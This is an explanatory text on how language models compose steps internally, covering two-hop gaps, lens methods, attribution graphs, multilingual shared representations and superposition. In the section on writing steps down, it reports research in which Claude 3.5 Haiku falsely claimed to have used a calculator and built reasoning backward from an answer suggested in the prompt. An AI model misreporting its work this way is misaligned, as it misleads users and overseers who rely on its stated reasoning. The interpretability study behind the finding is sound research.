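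Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement with newer models and 18 tasks. Some tasks require factual recall (find a landmark's country, then its capital), while others require arithmetic (add 100, then double) or vocabulary (find the antonym, then translate it into Spanish). Each prompt contains ten solved examples and then a new input. In one task, the right answer for the film "Cape Fear" is 1942, the birth year of its director, Martin Scorsese.

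The gap for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters ranged from 20 to 100 percent, depending on the task. Across tasks, how often this model got both steps right had no correlation with how often it got the combination right. The researchers then compared more models on four of the tasks:

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
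| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but the improvement shrank with size, and the Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, which helped o4-mini a great deal and R1 much less. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

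Some of the gap probably comes from the prompts. They don't identify 1942 as the director's birth year, so a model has to infer the task from the ten examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it, though a clear gap remained.

### Two routes to the right answer

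Khandelwal and Pavlick next looked at questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly. They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result, which is 1 if that result is the top token, ½ if it is second, and so on. If the model computes $f(x)$ first, $f(x)$ should rise in the ranking before the final answer does.

In the antonym task, when the model was given a word such as "hot", the English antonym "cold" appeared in the middle layers, followed by the Spanish "frío". In the film task, the director's name never appeared before the birth year. In about 82 percent of all examples, the intermediate result was either clearly absent, with a peak reciprocal rank below 0.1, or clearly present, with a peak of at least 0.5. Tasks with the same formal structure could also differ. For example, adding 10 and then doubling left different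 traces from adding 100 and then doubling.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the model goes directly from input to answer, without computing an intermediate result, when a single shift is enough. This means that adding one fixed vector $v$ to the vector of any input gives a vector close to that of its answer. They fitted a shift for each task on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift fitted, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result, and the fit accounted for about two thirds of the variation in that trace between tasks ($r^2=0.65$).

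It is easy to see why antonyms resist this treatment. Suppose every Spanish word lies at the same offset $s$ from its English equivalent. One shift $v$ would then have to satisfy both

$$\text{hot}+v=\text{cold}+s \quad\text{and}\quad \text{cold}+v=\text{hot}+s.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives hot − cold = cold − hot, which is true only if the two words have the same vector. So the model must do more than apply a shift, and it could, for example, find the antonym first.

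For birth years, there may be a simpler explanation. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of "1942" is "194", and the analysis covers only the pass that produces this first token. A film's approximate age greatly narrows down the decade of its director's birth, so the director's identity might matter only for the last digit, which the next pass produces. A single shift would also fit easily if nearly all the first tokens were a few similar ones, such as "193", "194" and "195".

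The correlation also rests on only 12 tasks, since the model got too few examples right on the other six, and three of the 12 are the antonym task in different languages. With a different method of reading the hidden states, $r^2$ fell to 0.30. A missing trace may also mean only that the model stores the result in a form the logit lens cannot read.

To check whether the intermediate results matter, Khandelwal and Pavlick moved hidden states between tasks. For example, they might take a state from a prompt that asks for the German antonym of "big" and insert it into one that asks for the Spanish antonym of "hot". If the state contains "small", the Spanish word for "small" should become more likely, and on average it did. But the German word for "small" became more likely by about the same amount, so the state also carried either the finished German answer or the instruction to produce German.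 The effect was smaller for questions about companies, and in arithmetic the inserted state mostly carried over the finished answer.

Across tasks, a visible intermediate result $f(x)$ was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2=0.22$), and in several tasks it was also present when the model answered wrongly.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A single question can involve both routes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model identifies Texas on the way, and used a method that draws what they call an attribution graph:

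1. They trained a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, built from 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.
2. For a given prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added a correction wherever the substitute's output differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output up or down, then removed the connections that made little difference.
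4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In simplified form, the result was:

```
Dallas ----> Texas ----------+
  |                          |
  |                          +---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
  |                          |            ^
  |    capital -> say a -----+            |
  |               capital                 |
  +---------------------------------------+
```

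The path through "Texas" is the two-step computation. The line at the bottom is a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the state.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

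This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate result. The prompt still contained "Dallas", yet the model answered with the capital of the state that the researchers had put in. The shortcut was evidently too weak to prevent this. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but a few needed a stronger intervention, so the second step may not work equally well for every kind of place.

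This work is weaker evidence about language models in general. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moved particular information from one word to another.

### Concepts that a model could name

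In a larger Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of swap on many questions. They looked for representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies which tokens a hidden state makes more likely, now or later in the text.

A small change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ spreads through the later layers and changes the final one. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the final state moves when each number in the earlier state does. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in each:

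$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

They then applied the model's unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing, which is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model but a poor one earlier. The averaging matters because a representation of an ant might push the model towards saying "6" in a question about legs, but over many kinds of text it mainly makes the word "ant" more likely.

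The lens gives each token a direction in the space of hidden states, which researchers can use to edit a state. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a simplified example with three dimensions, "spider" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (5, 1, 7). Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" gives (1, 5, 7) and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues made the corresponding swap in Claude's hidden states, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

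They ran such swaps on 50 two-hop questions. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate results took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". This is evidence that the swap did not simply insert the answer, as it would if the "ant" direction already contained some "6".

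Longer calculations show the same order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 correctly gives 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top first, then 42, then 49. A compiler's three-address code would assign the same values to its temporary names in the same order.

A compositional system should also be able to use one meaning in many operations. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the correct answer for China each time. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. So some concepts behave like inputs that many operations can use. The researchers suspect that in many of the remaining failures, the model's own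 representation of the concept doesn't correspond to any single token.

### What the workspace reading adds

The directions that the lens identifies account for at most 10 percent of the variation in hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part matters more than the rest. They built representations of intermediate results without using the lens, then split each into a component along the lens directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the lens component changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they stopped the change from reaching the lens directions.

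They compare this small set of representations to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, from neuroscience, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and a piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared store that all of them can read. The store holds little at once, and routine processes can run without it.

The comparison leads to the prediction that a model can hold information in the workspace without using it from there. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, but only the answer about authors depended on it.

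So what the lens reads does not meet LLVM's standard for an intermediate representation. Claude evidently also had the same information elsewhere, and which copy it used depended on the task.

Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether sentences were acceptable, classify sentiment and find answers in a text. Its predictions for most words of ordinary text changed much less.

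The comparison with the brain is looser on other points. The theory relies on feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the study's researchers, and the study changed partly in response, so their view is not entirely independent.

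The lens also shows only which concepts are present. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how they are related or any other structure that the model imposes on them.

### When the first step comes too late

Even if models can compute intermediate results, a compositionality gap can arise because a transformer's layers run once per token, in a fixed order. A program, by contrast, can call the same subroutine twice. Suppose a model looks up who performed "Imagine" and then has to look up John Lennon's spouse. If the layers that could supply the spouse's name come before the layer at which "John Lennon" appears, the model can't use them.

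Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* on six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They first removed questions with obvious shortcuts. For example, if a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They then inserted hidden states into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what each state represents.

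Researchers could recover the intermediate result at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate result first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. Three other models also showed a delay, though in one it was very small. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the intermediate result appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly, so lateness can't be the whole explanation for wrong answers.

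In a more direct test, Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one, so that the model processed it through some of the same layers again. This repaired up to 66 percent of the wrong answers without new training. That figure counts a question as repaired if any choice of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. The result shows that the model often has what it needs to answer, but using the method in practice would require knowing which pair to choose.

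Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related problem in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on invented facts. All the facts appeared individually in training, but only some also appeared as parts of two-hop examples. Call these practised facts and the others isolated facts. On new two-hop questions, the results were:

| First step | Second step | Result |
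|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy |
| Isolated | Practised | Improvement late in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

The model failed on some questions even though it had learned every individual fact and had computed the intermediate result, the entity that links the two facts, by layer 5 of 8. On questions the model could answer, the researchers replaced its representation of this entity with a representation of the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly after the swap. By then, it represented an entity in much the same way wherever the entity appeared.

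The problem was that the upper layers never learned to look up an isolated fact starting from an internal representation. They didn't learn this because, when the model answers a question about an individual fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model could use the same lookup for both steps. It then answered all four kinds of question.

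Some models fail even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which each prompt gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. For example, it might say that Ann was born in 1950 and Dan in the same year as Ann, then ask for Dan's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time, and no model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reliably did better. Changing the wording or the architecture did not help. This isn't a limit of language models in general, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers nearly all of Gurnee and colleagues' two-hop questions. However, those questions are about well-known facts rather than new ones given in the prompt.

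### Writing the steps down

A model that is allowed to write out intermediate steps before it answers can avoid the problem of depth. In a chain of thought, it might first write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon". Lennon's name is now part of the text, so the early layers can process it like any other name, and only a one-hop question remains. The effect is similar to copying a hidden state back to an earlier layer, except that nobody has to choose the layers.

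A language model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. An 80-layer model that writes 50 tokens can run up to 4,000 layers in sequence before it answers. But each token holds little information. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers.

Writing out the steps does seem to reduce how much a model has to store in its hidden states. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active lens directions, Claude's performance on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered immediately. They conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to keep in its workspace.

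A chain of thought is therefore an intermediate representation in words, which the model builds between the question and the answer and then reads. But it need not describe how the model got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed it computing this.
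- For a problem that required the cosine of 23423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the model was apparently guessing.
- In another version, the prompt added that somebody had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

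In the last example, the model worked backward from the suggested answer, 4, to written steps that look like a calculation leading to it. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the steps changed to lead to that one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion made the model second-guess itself, but it still computed the root correctly. These are single examples that the researchers chose with a good idea of what they would find, so they don't show how often a model's written steps differ from its computation.

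The architecture makes mismatches possible. While writing "0.8", the model can attend to the suggested answer in the prompt and its hidden states at any earlier position, as well as the steps it has written. It can therefore write a false step and still compute its answer another way.

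## Do multilingual models translate through a shared internal representation?

The designers of Rosetta and similar systems had to write their interlingua by hand. Developers now train a single network on many languages without giving it an interlingua, and researchers have found something similar in its hidden states. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning in different languages tend to have similar hidden states, and editing those states changes the output in several languages. But this shared representation is usually closest to the language that dominates the training data, and the hidden states also contain information about the input language.

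### Translating between languages never paired in training

By 2016 Google Translate supported more than 100 languages, so a separate network for each pair of source and target languages would have required about 10,000 networks. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues instead trained one network on many pairs (*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). They kept the design of Google's existing system, adding only a marker to each input to name the target language.

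In one experiment, the training data paired Portuguese with English and Spanish with English, but never Portuguese with Spanish. The network could still translate Portuguese into Spanish directly, which researchers call zero-shot translation. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | 21.6 |
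| Zero-shot, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.8 |
| Two steps, through English | 30.9 |
| Trained on Portuguese→Spanish | 31.5 |

The second row improves on the first because of extra examples that translate from Spanish or into Portuguese, even though the task is to translate from Portuguese into Spanish. Johnson and colleagues believed that these examples could help only because the network had learned a form of interlingua.

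They also looked for a shared representation directly. They took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean, had a network translate each version into the other two languages, and plotted the vectors it used while generating the translations. The vectors clustered by meaning. One cluster, for a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, contained vectors from all three source languages.

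This is a test of compositional generalisation in which the parts are languages. With a complete interlingua, a network that has learned to translate from Spanish and into Japanese should translate Spanish directly into Japanese about as well as it does through English. The network tested did much worse, scoring 9.1 directly and 18.0 through English. In the Portuguese–Spanish model, many zero-shot translations formed a separate cluster. Zero-shot translations tended to be worse when their vectors were further from those produced by translating the same sentence through a trained route (the correlation between distance and quality was −0.42). So these models had at most a partial interlingua.

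*A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) describes a network deliberately built to have a shared representation. Every sentence passes through a shared module between the source and target languages. This network did significantly better at zero-shot translation than a fully shared network like Google's. However, large language models can also translate without such a module.

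### English words in the middle layers

A language model trained mostly on English might handle other languages by translating them into English internally. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2 models in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). About 90 percent of Llama 2's training text is English and only 0.13 percent is Chinese, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens.

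In their main task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The model should write "花", which means "flower". No English appears in the prompt or the answer. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could use the logit lens to read the probabilities of "花" and "flower" at every layer. In the largest model, they found three phases:

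- In layers 1 to 40, neither word had a noticeable probability.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word was more likely.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The pattern was similar in the smaller models and in a task where the model filled in a missing word. The detour was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and it disappeared when that word was Chinese.

This result could mean that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". It could also mean that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, and that this concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading. The logit lens can't show which is correct, because it turns every hidden state into a ranking of tokens.

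A made-up example with three dimensions shows how the logit lens could favor an English word even when the hidden state represents a concept in neither language. The first number represents the concept, the second the language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and the third everything else. "Flower" is (2, 1, 0), "花" is (1, −2, 0), and the hidden state is (3, 0, 5). The logit lens scores each word by its dot product with the state, which gives 6 for "flower" and 3 for "花". After softmax, "flower" is $e^3\approx 20$ times as likely as "花", even though the state's language number is 0. If later layers change the state to (3, −3, 5), the scores become 3 and 9, making "花" the more likely word.

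The 5 in the hidden state affects neither score. Wendler and colleagues found that, until about layer 70, much of the real hidden state also pointed in directions that matter little for predicting the next word. Those directions could hold concepts that no single word expresses. But a model that translated through English would also need to store context, so this is only weak support for their interpretation.

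The difference matters when English lacks a distinction, such as the one Swedish and Danish make between two kinds of uncle. A model that translated from Swedish to Danish through the English word "uncle" would lose the distinction, but a model that translated through a concept near "uncle" could keep it.

In 2025 Clément Dumas, Wendler and others reported better evidence for concepts shared across languages. They moved hidden states between translation prompts and could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other. They also averaged the states for one concept over several languages and inserted the average into a new prompt. The models then translated the concept better, which is hard to explain if each state depends on one language.

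### Arithmetic, code and logical forms

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the claim beyond human languages. They proposed that a model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether the input is text, arithmetic, code, an image or a sound. On their account, the dominant training language "scaffolds" this shared space, so researchers can partly interpret it in that language using the logit lens. They named the hypothesis after a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from separate systems such as sight and hearing.

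A comparison of models shows that English is not essential to the shared representation. When Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, processed English text, the logit lens showed more Chinese than English in the middle layers. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers but still represented translations of the same text similarly.

Wu and colleagues also tested arithmetic, code and logical forms, with more surprising results. The hidden states for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. After a model read the start of a Python list, `[1.0, 2.0,`, its middle layers favoured "and", which could continue the list in English. The state for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was closer to the state for its logical form, taken from COGS, than to the state for the same form with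 the two names swapped, so the similarity did not come only from shared words. BLOOM did little better than chance on this comparison.

To test whether models use the shared space, the researchers intervened on it through English words:

- They took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while Llama 3 continued Spanish or Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment about as effectively as using the Spanish or Chinese words.
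- They added the difference between the states for "two" and "three" after "4=1+". The models then wrote "4=1+2+1" instead of "4=1+3" in more than 90 percent of cases at the best strength.
- They added the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" after `range(` in Python. Llama 2 then wrote the version with two arguments instead of one in up to 67 percent of cases.

The sentiment result is the most convincing evidence for translation, because the edit came from one language and the output was in another. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence, because a model can compute the missing 1 from "4=1+2" without a shared representation. The result with "start" and "end" may not depend on English, because programmers also use those words as names for these arguments.

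### Features that several languages share

Lindsey and colleagues looked for sharing at the level of individual features. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence, which asks for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. In simplified form, the attribution graphs looked like this:

```
small -------+
             +---> large ---+
opposite ----+              +---> "large", "grand" or "大"
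                            |
language of the prompt -----+
```

The features for smallness, opposites and largeness were largely the same in all three languages. Features specific to one language were mostly near the input and the output. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features, the "small" features with "hot" features, or one language's features with another's, the model's answer changed to match.

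As with a Rosetta derivation, the answer behaves like the French word for opposite(small), and the operation, the word it applies to, and the output language can each change independently. This independence is good evidence of a compositional process, but only for one short type of sentence.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than smaller models did. English still had an advantage because the shared features connected more directly to English output words, while other languages relied more on their own output features. Summaries of the study therefore differ. Anthropic wrote that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, while *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models often use English as their default.

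The amount of sharing also depends on the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, measured sharing as the number of features active in both versions of a text, divided by the number active in either. If the English and French versions each activate 60 features and have 20 in common, the overlap is 20/100, or 0.2. In translated paragraphs, the last sentences usually overlapped more than the first. For unrelated sentences, the last usually overlapped less than the first, so position alone does not explain the increase. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads. They present the result as preliminary, but if it holds, experiments on single words may underestimate sharing.

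Models also share grammar across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) identified features for number, gender and tense that work across many languages in two models with 8 billion parameters. Removing only these features reduced a classifier's accuracy on the grammatical concepts to near chance. Ferrando and Costa-jussà, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that Gemma 2B uses the same direction for a subject's number in English and Spanish. The shared space therefore contains more than an interlingua of meaning, which would not need to include the grammatical gender of "table".

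### Meaning and language in the same vector

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that it is easy to tell the input language from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. This should be hard in the middle layers if they are free of any particular language. The study used 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the hidden states for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98 percent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

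This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results. Suppose two numbers record the topic of a sentence and a third records its language:

| Sentence | Vector | Squared distance from the first |
|---|---|---|
| English, about flowers | (1, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Chinese translation | (1, 0, −2) | 16 |
| Chinese, about taxes | (0, 1, −2) | 18 |
| English, about taxes | (0, 1, 2) | 2 |

The English sentence about flowers is closer to its translation than to the other Chinese sentence, and this is the comparison Wu and colleagues tested. But it is closest to the other English sentence, so the sentences also group by language. A vector can encode both a sentence's language and the meaning it shares with its translation, and later layers need information about the language to produce the right words.

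How much English appears in a model's hidden states depends on the method used to read them. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens showed a lot of English, even for questions in other languages. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output, mostly showed the language of the task. The third method learned which region of the vector space each language usually occupies and checked which region a state fell in. It showed less English than the logit lens, and in the highly multilingual model Apertus it sometimes placed a state in the region of a language that was neither English nor the language of the question. Nobody knows the true "internal language" of a hidden state, if it has one, so the comparison can't show which method is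 right. But it weakens any claim that a model thinks in English when the only evidence is the logit lens.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and found that shared representations developed even without English or any other dominant language. The lean towards English therefore seems to come from the training data.

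### Costs for languages far from English

Sharing doesn't benefit all languages equally. According to *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), evaluations consistently find that models do better in English on question answering and reasoning, and their written reasoning often drifts into English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that hidden states resemble those for English more closely in languages with plenty of training data. It adds that this similarity may only reflect the same correct answers.

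A model may have shared machinery that works badly for some languages. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require several facts, like the two-hop questions about Dallas and "Imagine". In languages with less training data, a shared set of attention heads failed to pass information to the parts of the model that store the next fact. Further training of only those heads improved the answers considerably. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the problem to an earlier stage, where the model receives English words whole but many words of other languages in fragments. The signal that reaches the shared middle layers may then be too weak.

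Wendler and colleagues also worry that concepts which lean towards English could carry English associations into other languages, but they did not test this. Wu and colleagues note that number words are a poor basis for arithmetic because languages build them differently. For example, the Danish word for 92, "tooghalvfems", means 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20.

### Comparison with a designed interlingua

Rosetta's designers could list every symbol in their interlingua and every rule for combining symbols. Researchers can name some of the features that a language model shares between languages, but they have no complete list of them and no set of rules for combining them. The interlingua built into the 2018 network is only slightly more explicit. Its designers knew where it was, but it still consisted of learned vectors.

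A designed interlingua also has to hold the whole meaning of the source sentence, because the generator for the target language has nothing else to work from. A transformer can still attend to the source sentence while it writes a translation, so its shared features can omit some of that meaning. The swaps of "small" and "opposite" show that these features influence the answer, but not that they would be sufficient without the rest of the hidden states.

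Both kinds of interlingua are biased towards particular languages. Abstract Meaning Representation leans towards English, as its designers acknowledged, and Llama 2 and Baichuan-2 lean towards their dominant training language. A model can also favour one of two closely related languages. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, but Martins and Dunn found that Llama 3.2 1B tends to place such sentences closer to Spanish.

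The clearest advantage of a designed representation is that it is easier to inspect. A person can print a Rosetta derivation and read all of it, whereas three ways of reading the same hidden state can suggest three different languages. But a language model can translate ordinary text, which Rosetta could not, and it can learn Swedish without anyone splitting the entry for "uncle" by hand. People can't look up whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of uncle, so they have to test its translations or intervene on its hidden states.

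## What is superposition, and is it a form of compositionality?

A hidden state can record a sentence's topic, its language and much else at once. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the hidden state has dimensions, with some interference between them. Like compositionality, superposition lets a limited system cover many cases, but it only stores features and provides no rule for combining their meanings. It also works best when few features are active at once, so it partly conflicts with compositionality.

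### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in its vector space. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and value $f_i$ on the current input, the hidden state is roughly

$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,w_i.$$

For example, if "written in French" is the direction (1, 0) and "about dogs" is (0, 1), the state for a French text that briefly mentions a dog might be (1, 0.3). The dot product of the state with a feature's direction gives the feature's value.

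The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also give a reason to expect this. Neural networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the previous layer stores it as a direction. They found it harder to define a feature, and their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

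The hypothesis does not imply superposition, since a network might have no more features than dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that superposition requires only some features to be directions, not all of them.

Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but such neurons can have other causes. Suppose a network stores one feature in each of two neurons. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and don't interfere. To show superposition, researchers have to show that the directions overlap and that the features can still be recovered.

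### What the toy models learned

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to see whether they would take advantage of this. Each network receives a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h$, and tries to recover the original:

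$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. The bias $b$ adds a fixed amount to each readout, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With it, the result depends on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, the networks learned these arrangements:

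- When the features were never zero, the two most important ones got directions at right angles, and the network ignored the others.
- At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90 percent sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues explain the role of sparsity using two features that share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the network stores $h=f_1-f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. Errors occur only when both are present, because then $h$ is 0 and both seem absent. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always reporting the second as absent gives an expected squared error of $p$, so sharing the dimension is better when $p$ is below ½. At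 $p=0.1$, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

The ReLU is essential here because it separates positive from negative values. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance in each feature, no matter how sparse the features are. So a linear probe can score badly on a feature that the network stores and can recover.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

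$$D_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. For a feature in an opposite pair, this is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponded to a shape, such as ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges on a sphere would arrange themselves if they repelled one another. The researchers thought that shapes this neat might be partly a quirk of the toy model.

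Their results for related features may generalise better. The networks tended to put two features at right angles if they always occurred together, and in opposite directions if they never did. So interference was mainly between features that the networks did not have to represent at the same time.

### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Give five features unit vectors at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so before the bias and the ReLU, the network reads:

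| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

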